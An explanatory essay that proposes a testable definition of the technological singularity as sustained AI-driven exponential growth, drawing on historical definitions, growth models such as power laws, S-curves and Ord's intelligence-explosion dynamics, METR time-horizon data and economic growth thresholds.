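# The singularity as sustained AI-driven exponential growth, and how to test for human-level AI

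## The definition and the older meanings of singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which artificial intelligence makes technology advance faster than people can follow. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century and placed the event in the future. In 2026, several heads of technology companies began to say it had arrived.

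*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects claims about the singularity's arrival. The entrepreneur Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered it on 1 January, though their letter also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, spoke more cautiously of "the foothills of the singularity".

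Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made two conflicting statements within five months about whether the singularity had begun. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him in December placing humanity "on the eve of the singularity". If the singularity had begun by July, it could not still be approaching in December. Altman may just have been talking loosely, but neither statement had a fixed meaning he could be held to because, as Sanders notes, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

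People who deny that the singularity has arrived also define it in different ways. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus calls the claim "laughable" because he takes the word to mean a step beyond machines that can do anything a human expert can. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks a singularity should be "good at everything and change everything". Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, agrees that AI is slowly becoming the main means of improving AI, but says people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint.

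Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), say a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. They hold that current AI meets neither condition. A model's internal parameters stay fixed once training ends, so the model learns nothing from what it does, and people have to start every new training run. They also deny that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. The point about fixed parameters is weaker than it looks, because a model that writes the code and runs the experiments for its successor contributes to a loop of improvement across generations, even if no model changes while running. Their point that people start each run is stronger, since Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in the summer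 that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

Much of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026), a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that "the singularity is here". He meant that AI had begun to speed up science as a whole, and he cited AI work on open mathematical problems, drug candidates and the remote operation of laboratory equipment. Marcus could accept all of these examples and still deny that the singularity is here.

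### The working definition

One testable definition of the singularity is sustained exponential growth driven by AI that has reached human-level capability, as shown on a broad battery of objective tests. This working definition combines elements from different traditions and does not come from any single author. It has five parts, each of which can fail while the others hold: the exponential form of the growth, the quantity that grows and for how long, AI as the cause, human-level capability, and proof of that capability by a test battery.

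Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. The time it takes to double, called the doubling time, is also constant. Something that grows by 7 percent a year doubles in a little over ten years and reaches eight times its starting level after about 31. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way, so exponential growth alone is no sign of anything extraordinary. It also has no natural beginning. Seth points out in Live Science that from any position on the curve, the stretch ahead looks impossibly steep and the stretch behind looks flat, so the feeling of standing at a critical moment is worthless as evidence. A steady curve therefore cannot date the start of the singularity. That date would have to be defined by something else, such as the day AI becomes the main cause of growth, the day a system passes the tests for human-level AI, or a visible switch from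 slow growth to fast.

The working definition doesn't specify what has to grow. The Collisons looked at businesses, and Kahn reports that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe's Atlas service more than doubled. Clark looked at the pace of science. Altman, in the December interview, said that gross domestic product "may go down" while people's lives get much better, because AI will make things so cheap. If GDP were the measure, that future would count as a recession. The definition also doesn't specify how long growth must last to be "sustained". Stripe's surge began in January, so it has lasted less than a year and could still be a temporary boom.

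AI must also cause the growth, not merely be present while it happens. The mechanism most writers have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. According to Axios, the industry had not yet fully achieved this. The working definition does not require it, though. Human-level AI doing ordinary work in laboratories, offices and factories would qualify if that work kept the growth going, even if people still designed every new model. A singularity could therefore occur under this definition without meeting Riemer and Peter's first condition.

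Human-level AI is AI that matches people over a stated range of tasks. A common near-synonym is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means AI that is both broad and capable. How high a standard "human-level" sets depends on which tasks and which people are chosen. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that an AGI should do as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Nearly everyone would fail those two, so a system could match a typical adult on every task and still be far below the level Marcus has in mind.

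The last part concerns evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. "Objective" here means that the scoring rule settles the result, rather than a judge's impression. That excludes the oldest proposal, Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Seth calls it a test "of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". A score also needs a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Live Science reports that on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual problems meant to be new to whoever attempts them, the best AI system had scored 30.2 percent as of 24 July 2026, while people generally score close to 100. By contrast, Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 doctoral-level questions across a wide range of subjects, and hardly any individual could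 do well outside their own field. The two benchmarks could easily rank the same machine and person in opposite orders, which is the reason for wanting a test battery, a collection of tests that together cover a broad range of abilities.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word entered the discussion of technology through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend, a leading mathematician, about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is a single sentence and does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than simply growing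 to infinity. Ulam does not say whether either man had this technical sense in mind. If they did, the metaphor was originally about the breakdown of orderly behaviour.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000. His passage on the intelligence explosion does not contain the word singularity, but later writers connected the two. The philosopher David Chalmers begins *The Singularity*,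 a survey of the arguments, by remarking that people now often call the intelligence explosion the singularity.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did the most to join them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up" along with their users, from people and computers growing so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or from biologists improving the human brain. Once such minds drove progress, it would speed up and would include the creation of still more intelligent minds, on a shorter time scale. Vinge called this a singularity because it was a point where "our models must be discarded" and a different reality would take over. He thought von Neumann had seemed to mean normal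 technical progress, whereas for Vinge superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity".

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the idea popular and shifted the emphasis to growth curves. Kurzweil expected machines to overtake the collective intelligence of humanity and people to merge with them, but his main evidence was the "law of accelerating returns", a trend he traced back through the whole history of technology and biological evolution. As Sandberg summarises it in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, each stage of progress supplies better methods for the next, so progress is exponential. Success then attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows. Any one technology, such as the shrinking transistor, eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it and continues the exponential growth. The working definition includes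 the exponential growth but not the rising growth rate.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg surveyed the literature and found nine meanings of "singularity". He warns that they overlap and that writers mix them freely (Vinge's essay uses several), and he notes that some critics would rather drop the term. The right-hand column of the table below compares each meaning with the working definition.

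| Sandberg's meaning | What the word refers to | Part of the working definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic growth and social change linked to it | Yes, in the exponential form |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of newer technology | Allowed, not required |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Allowed, not required |
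| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | Allowed; human level is enough |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee | No |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings higher payoffs and more instability, until a crisis | No |
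| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it begins to slow | No; this would mark the end of the exponential phase |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite within a finite time | No |

Sandberg finds three major groupings in the list: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already divided the ideas in nearly the same way. A summary on the Alignment Forum associates accelerating change with Kurzweil, the event horizon with Vinge, and the intelligence explosion with Good.

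The working definition belongs with accelerating change, but it is much narrower than Kurzweil's version. Kurzweil puts the inventions of agriculture and the transistor on the same trend as AI, so his curve was rising long before computers existed. The working definition counts only growth caused by AI that has already reached human level.

Sandberg adds further distinctions that apply across the nine meanings. A singularity might be confined to one system or a small group, or it might transform the whole economy. It might happen at the speed of computers or over historical time. The working definition doesn't specify how widespread the growth must be, so a single laboratory whose research output kept doubling could arguably qualify. The definition fits better with what Vinge (2005) called a soft takeoff, which lasts years, than with a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours,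 too soon to establish a growth trend. He suggested that in a soft takeoff people might still be arguing about exactly when it began and ended, which is a fair description of 2026 if a soft takeoff is under way.

### What the working definition leaves out

The largest omission from the working definition is unpredictability, which was Vinge's reason for borrowing the word "singularity". The two ideas seem to conflict, because saying that a quantity doubles every so many years is a forecast, and the prediction horizon is the claim that forecasts fail. They could both hold, though, since people could predict total output without knowing what it will consist of. A correct forecast of economic growth made in 1900 would not have described television. There is a practical reason to leave unpredictability out, which is that it depends on who is predicting and there is no obvious way to measure it.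 But without it, the working definition could hold in a world that its inhabitants found quite easy to understand.

The definition also omits superintelligence, and Vinge would have objected to that. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and he did not count that as a singularity. Marcus's complaint in 2026 has the same basis. In practice, though, the two meanings may be closer than they seem. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind of human quality that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. Software that matches a person can run faster than a person and in many copies, so human-level AI in Good's or Vinge's sense would probably be weakly superhuman soon after it appeared. Vinge also had little doubt that anyone who could build a machine equal to a human could build a better one shortly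 afterwards.

Infinite progress is the easiest of the three to give up. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought it plausible, and he regrets that the mathematical sound of the word "singularity" has led some readers to dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible. Vinge explained in 2005 that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Exponential growth avoids the objection because the quantity is finite on every date. The name is still a little odd, because a curve with a constant doubling time is regular everywhere and so has no singularity on it.

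## Exponential, faster-than-exponential and infinite growth

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but growth that is only slightly faster can get there on a definite date. What separates the two is how strongly the present size of a quantity feeds back into its growth. Economists commonly write this feedback as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes it as the starting point for a study of AI systems that help build better AI systems.

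A is the quantity that is growing, such as the capability of AI systems, the stock of knowledge or a population. The left-hand side is the speed at which A increases. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r sets the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, $kA^{r-1}$. When r is below 1, this rate falls as A grows, so growth is slower than exponential. When r is 1, the rate is always k, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the rate rises with A without limit, so growth is super-exponential.

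Integrating the equation from a starting level $A_0$ gives, for any r other than 1,

$$A(t) = \left[A_0^{1-r} - (r-1)kt\right]^{-1/(r-1)}$$

With r above 1, the bracket shrinks by the same amount every year, and A is one divided by a power of the bracket. A therefore becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at

$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{1-r}}{k(r-1)}$$

This is a finite-time singularity. With r below 1, the bracket grows instead and A stays finite forever.

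Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.03 per year, so that every version begins by growing at 3 percent a year.

| Years | r = 0 (straight line) | r = 1/2 | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 33.3 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

In the exponential case, every doubling takes 23.1 years. With r = 2, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the one after that 4.2. The intervals keep halving and add up to 33.3 years, so infinitely many doublings occur before then. The two curves are close together for the first decade, and a smaller r would keep them close for much longer. At r = 1.1, the singularity comes in year 333, and after 33.3 years A has grown 2.87-fold, against 2.72-fold for the exponential. Even slightly noisy data would make those two curves hard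 to tell apart.

Human population growth is the best-known real case of r above 1. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large improves its technology at twice the percentage rate. He also assumed that technology limits how many people the land can feed, so population keeps pace with technology. Together, these make the percentage growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the r = 2 case. Kremer's data fit this fairly well over a very long span. Population grew by about 0.0003 percent a year a million years ago, 0.19 percent in the eleventh century, 0.83 percent in the early twentieth and 2 percent in the 1960s, with interruptions such as the Black Death.

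Then the growth rate levelled off and began to fall. Several researchers had fitted curves on which the population became infinite at a definite date, and Sandberg notes that the real population stopped following them after 1970. One reason, included in Kremer's fuller model, is that population growth declines once incomes are high enough. Better technology no longer produced proportionally more people, so the feedback loop broke well before the date when the population was supposed to become infinite. The model was still useful because, unlike an exponential, it captured the most important fact about the preceding ten thousand years, which is that growth kept getting faster.

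That conclusion doesn't depend on r = 2, because any r above 1 gives a singularity if projected far enough forward. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* re-examines Kremer's claim for the size of the world economy, and a commenter on the same post estimates an exponent equivalent to r = 1.55 since 10,000 BC.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the power-law equation every super-exponential case ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. Let the speed of growth be any positive function f(A). Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all the steps gives the total time from the starting level to infinity:

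$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

If dA/dt = A log A and A starts above 1, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. But A still needs infinite time to become infinite, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which goes to infinity, though extremely slowly. The solution is $A_0^{e^t}$, a double exponential whose growth rate grows exponentially. Squaring the logarithm, to give dA/dt = A(log A)², is enough to produce a singularity, where A becomes infinite in finite time.

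Kurzweil believed that technology was growing double-exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he plotted the computing speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He called the singularity a "nearly vertical phase" in which growth rates stay finite. The figures show growth speeding up, but three doubling times aren't enough to distinguish a double exponential from, say, a hyperbola, which would reach infinity in a finite time.

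Sandberg found a weak point in Kurzweil's model. Kurzweil lets knowledge grow at a percentage rate proportional to the available computing resources, and lets those resources grow exponentially at a fixed rate. Sandberg asks why knowledge wouldn't also speed up the growth of resources, and says that any such feedback would produce a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil himself argues verbally that success attracts more resources, so the question is a good one. But "any" is slightly too strong, because if resources grew only with the logarithm of knowledge, the result would be A log A again. Kurzweil later defended roughly that form, suggesting that a network of n people is worth about log n to each of them, or n log n in total.

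### How long each round takes

All these equations treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a better AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and whether a singularity is possible depends heavily on it.

If every round takes the same time, even very strong feedback can't produce a singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. With r = 2 again, A starting at 1 and k = 1 per year, A reaches infinity after one year in the continuous equation. If the same rule operates in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A, then A is only 2 after one year, and 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the next four. This growth is double-exponential, and its doubling times shrink towards zero, but A is finite in every year. Ord concludes that strong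 feedback working in rounds normally produces super-exponential growth without a singularity, which is a narrow special case in the continuous equations.

A singularity requires the rounds to get shorter quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Rounds lasting a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year, but rounds lasting one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on have no finite total. If the rounds shrink fast enough, the gain per round hardly matters, provided that A eventually passes every finite level.

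Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity, because the rounds don't shorten quite fast enough. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, yet the growth ends in a singularity. These cases also show that whether growth ends in a singularity can matter little in practice. The singularity in the second case arrives after about 100 units of time. After three units, A has risen by only about 3 in that case, while in the first it has already passed any number that one could write out.

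In a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, each round of improvement is shorter than the last, as required. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster and runs on the computers it improves. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole endless series takes four years. But the rounds can't shrink forever. Ord thinks redesigning the software tools around a model might take seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the most advanced method of making chips takes decades. Each of these loops probably has a minimum time.

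With such a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Human researchers first produce modest exponential growth. As AI does more of the work, the rounds shorten and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential for a while. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and later it levels off near some ceiling. If he is right, the sustained exponential growth in the working definition would come after the most dramatic acceleration. The forecast depends on A growing by a fixed proportion in each round, which Ord finds plausible but does not derive.

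### Whether "exponential" is the right choice

An exponential curve looks the same from every position on it, as Seth points out, because $e^{k(t+s)} = e^{ks}e^{kt}$, so moving along the curve by any interval $s$ only multiplies every value by a constant. In the worked example, the curve looks the same 23.1 years later if the vertical scale is doubled. Kurzweil has written of a "knee" in the curve, beyond which growth turns explosive. The blog post *Singularity is near* (2005) argues that the knee moves when the chart's scale changes, and always seems to be in the recent past. Kevin Kelly adds in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

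Kurzweil's *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) concedes that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but says that its effects do not. Only a few thousand scientists noticed when the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, but the same three doublings starting from 10 million changed the world. This is a fair reply, but it only identifies when the quantity reaches some important level. It doesn't depend on the growth being exponential, because linear growth would eventually reach the same level.

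Exponential growth is also too common to signal anything new. Savings grow exponentially, and the computer scientist Ed Felten points out in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that national economies have done so over long periods.

A more technical worry is that growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge condition. At r = 0.99 growth is slower than exponential, and at r = 1.01 it ends in a singularity. Some economists nevertheless accept only r = 1 for the growth of knowledge. According to Sandberg, they argue that a higher value implies infinite knowledge at a future date, while a lower one implies that knowledge began from nothing at a definite date in the past. Sandberg replies, convincingly, that a model doesn't have to hold for all time. An r of 1.2 might describe fifty years of growth very well and then stop applying.

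Exponential growth can arise without a lucky value of r, which weakens the knife-edge worry. Things that copy themselves grow exponentially as long as twice as many of them make twice as many copies, which is true of bacteria and might be true of factories run by robots. Technology can also grow exponentially when an outside input does. Kremer discusses an equation by the economist Charles Jones in which the growth of technology depends on population as well as on existing technology. If feedback is weaker than r = 1 and population grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into exponential growth at the rate n/(1 − r). At r = 0.5, population growth of 1 percent a year leads to technology growth of 2 percent a year. But the outside input sustains this growth, and if people supply that input, the growth would hardly count as driven by AI.

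Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system. Ord points out that, because an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, one could equally say the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Taking the logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth, but a finite-time singularity remains one because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite. There is an obvious way to count goods or companies but not to measure intelligence, so a definition based on exponential growth in intelligence means little without a specified scale.

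One fix is to read the definition as "at least exponential". Otherwise the definition would exclude a world whose growth rate kept rising, which nobody intends. This reading also removes the need to decide whether r is 1 or 1.1. But an ordinary savings account would still meet the definition, and the definition still gives no date for the singularity.

The other solution is to date the singularity by a break in the growth rate. Sandberg describes the economist Robin Hanson's finding that the history of world output fits a short series of exponentials better than a single hyperbola. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each switch was quick compared with the previous doubling time. On this view, the singularity would be the next switch, and exponential growth would then continue at the new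 rate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly argues in a comment on Felten's post that if growth rates rose far above today's, most people would call that a singularity, whatever eventually happened.

Dating the singularity from a break in the growth trend seems the better fix, and it combines easily with "at least exponential". It fits Ord's phases and excludes ordinary growth. But it requires a well-measured trend from before the break, and the choice of starting year can create the appearance of a break. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. On its original set of tasks, that length doubled every 196 days over the whole period and every 165 days from 2023 on, according to a table in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The faster rate is within the margin of error of the longer trend. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* starts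 from 2024 instead, reports a clear jump to tenfold growth a year, and forecasts that the pace will slow again by 2027.

Even a break in the rate might be too narrow a test. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, even if the basic shape of the curve stayed the same. Linear progress, for example, would become a steeper straight line. The working definition would exclude this case because the growth isn't exponential, however much it changed people's lives.

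### S-curves

No real quantity can grow exponentially forever. The usual alternative is the S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens out towards a ceiling. The simplest version, the logistic curve, adds one factor to the exponential equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{L}\right)$$

L is the ceiling. While A is small compared with L, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches L, the factor goes to zero and growth stops. Growth speeds up until A reaches half of L, then slows.

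In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that all natural growth follows S-curves and that Kurzweil mistook their early parts for exponentials. He correctly calculates that an S-curve and an exponential differ by 15 percent once growth has reached 13 percent of the ceiling, which leaves room for a further sevenfold rise. He also argues that a process with a serious impact on society must already have reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling, so nothing already important can grow more than about 14-fold. This doesn't follow, because a technology's importance to people has no fixed relation to how far it could eventually grow. Computers had already changed office work by 1990, and transistor counts, which doubled every two years under Moore's law, grew about a thousandfold over the next two decades.

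Knowing that growth has a ceiling is much less informative than knowing the ceiling's height, but early data contain almost no information about the height. As Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, early observations determine the growth rate k, but the factor that slows growth is then so close to 1 that small errors in the data hide its effect. In some S-curves, growth starts to slow only at half the ceiling, so for these curves even perfect data up to a level of 1 could not distinguish a ceiling of 2 from a ceiling of 5.

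Since the 1950s, forecasters have repeatedly fitted such curves to oil production and announced that the world peak was near, while production kept rising. A July 2020 forecast put the eventual worldwide total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, but the true count was at least ten times as high by the following year. Sandberg and colleagues find that fitted S-curves typically place the turning point too close to the present. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, reports a related bias towards low ceilings, which gets worse as the data get noisier.

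METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR fitted an exponential to the time horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same results for 15 leading models and got a turning point on 6 June 2025, less than six months before the release of the newest model in the data. That is where the known bias in S-curve fits would put it. Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they chose their curve to minimise that error, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the time horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable, and that data alone can't rule out either curve.

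They also model an AI system's capability as a product of components, such as the underlying language model and its later training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that if the inflection points come one after another, the product keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a falling rate, until the last component levels off. In this model, exponential progress lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. Kurzweil would agree with the mechanism, since he expects new technologies to replace exhausted ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the airspeed record as an example of progress built from three or four generations of technology. The two camps disagree about whether another breakthrough is coming, and fitting a curve to past data can't settle that.

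Later evidence counts against the June 2025 turning point, which implied that gains would shrink from then on. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, then wrote weeks later in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the ones for software engineering already looked much too conservative. In October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduced METR's exponential chart from its public data but questioned how useful time horizons are as a measure of capability. The chart may soon be unable to show whether progress is slowing, because METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours and the newest models fail at relatively few of them. If measured time horizons level off, progress may have slowed, or METR may only have run out of hard enough tasks.

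## What has to grow, how fast and for how long

World output has grown by about 3 percent a year in recent decades, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. That growth is already exponential and has lasted a long time. Anyone applying the working definition has to choose a quantity, a rate and a duration, and the choice of quantity alone can determine whether the definition is met.

### Candidate quantities

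Computing power is the easiest candidate to reject. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. The speed of the fastest supercomputers grew by 82 percent a year from 2007 to 2016, doubling every 14 months. If computing power were the measure, explosive growth would have begun before the transistor. Yet total factor productivity in the United States, the part of output that extra labour and capital can't explain, grew by only 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus's explanation is that an economy needs food, energy and materials as well as information, so growth in computing counts only in proportion to its economic value.

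World output includes that weighting, because it adds up goods and services at their prices. Measuring it as real GDP, as economists normally do, also addresses much of Altman's worry that GDP may fall as AI makes things cheap. Real GDP corrects for price changes, so it stays the same if the same goods cost half as much. The correction fails for a service that becomes free, because a price of zero gives it no weight.

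Output can also grow because more people work or because they work longer hours. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, excludes this growth, but automation can raise it even when output stays the same. Nordhaus points out that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none, although the aircraft carries no more passengers than before. An economy that replaced nearly all its workers and produced nothing extra would therefore show an enormous rise in labour productivity. Total factor productivity avoids this problem because it counts machines as inputs too. But statisticians can only calculate its growth as the part of output growth that the measured inputs don't explain, so errors in the output and input figures end up in it.

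People in the industry usually have AI capability in mind, but it fits the word "exponential" worst. A percentage score can't keep growing exponentially because it stops at 100. A deeper problem is that "grew by 10 percent" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Most test scores also lack a true zero. Scoring zero on a hard exam doesn't mean having zero ability, and adding easy questions would raise everyone's score.

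The same results can look like a plateau or an exponential, depending on the measure. Suppose an AI system scores 90, 95 and 97.5 percent in three successive years. Its score rises by less each year, but its error rate halves, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 percent, and its odds of a correct answer slightly more than double, from 9 to 19 to 39. METR's time horizon is better in this respect because it has a natural unit, hours of human work. However, it measures the length of tasks, and a four-hour task needn't require twice the ability of a two-hour one.

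Inflation-adjusted world output seems the best choice, with total factor productivity as a check on where the growth comes from. Output responds late, but people have proposed clearer thresholds for it than for any other quantity.

### How fast

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The table applies this to the main proposals.

| Rate of growth | Percent a year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
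|---|---|---|---|
| World economy in recent decades | 3 | 23 years | 1.3-fold |
| Hanson's industrial era | 12 | 6.3 years | 3-fold |
| Forecasting tournament's criterion | 15 | 5.0 years | 4-fold |
| Nordhaus's threshold | 20 | 3.8 years | 6-fold |
| Davidson's "explosive growth" | 30 | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| Hanson's possible next era | about 400,000 | 1 month | 10³⁶-fold |

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted three periods of exponential growth, for hunting, farming and industry, to estimates of world output over two million years. People lived near subsistence for most of that time, so the estimates rely heavily on population. The average error was 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. A similar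 jump from industry's doubling time of 6.3 years would give an economy that doubles every nine to sixteen days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the economy to switch within a century or so to doubling every month or faster.

This forecast is much less reliable than it looks, because it rests on two jumps between economic eras and a third from the growth of animal brains to the growth of hunting societies. A sum of four exponentials fits the same history almost as well, with an error of 1.8 percent, and gives a next doubling time between 18 days and four years. The world economy has also never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson inferred that figure by treating the observed doubling time of about 15 years as the middle of a slow transition to faster growth. Growth has since slowed. According to the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the fastest doubling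 on record took 15 years and ended in 1975, the next took 20, and the one after that has taken even longer.

The 15 percent criterion comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that participants estimated the chance that, in some year by 2100, inflation-adjusted world output would be more than 15 percent above its level in every earlier year. The median was 2.75 percent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 19 percent among experts. The superforecasters also gave a median chance of about 75 percent that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100. As a group, they thought AGI without explosive growth was much more likely than AGI with it. They made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT and would probably expect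 AGI sooner now, but the gap between their two answers mostly reflects their views on economics.

In a 2021 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. All three thresholds are beyond historical experience. Even the East Asian economies catching up with richer countries in the twentieth century peaked at about 12 percent a year, according to the research group Epoch AI, quoted in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025).

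Most economists who forecast the effects of AI expect nothing close to this. Of the 14 forecasts that Cunningham tabulates, 12 put AI's contribution to annual growth below 3 percentage points. The lowest, by Daron Acemoglu, is about 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that automating 23 percent of those will be profitable within ten years, so AI automates only 4.6 percent of all tasks. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18 percent a year in a scenario where AI automates all work within 20 years, and Epoch AI's model gives 30 percent by 2035. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, expects such growth to take longer than the model suggests.

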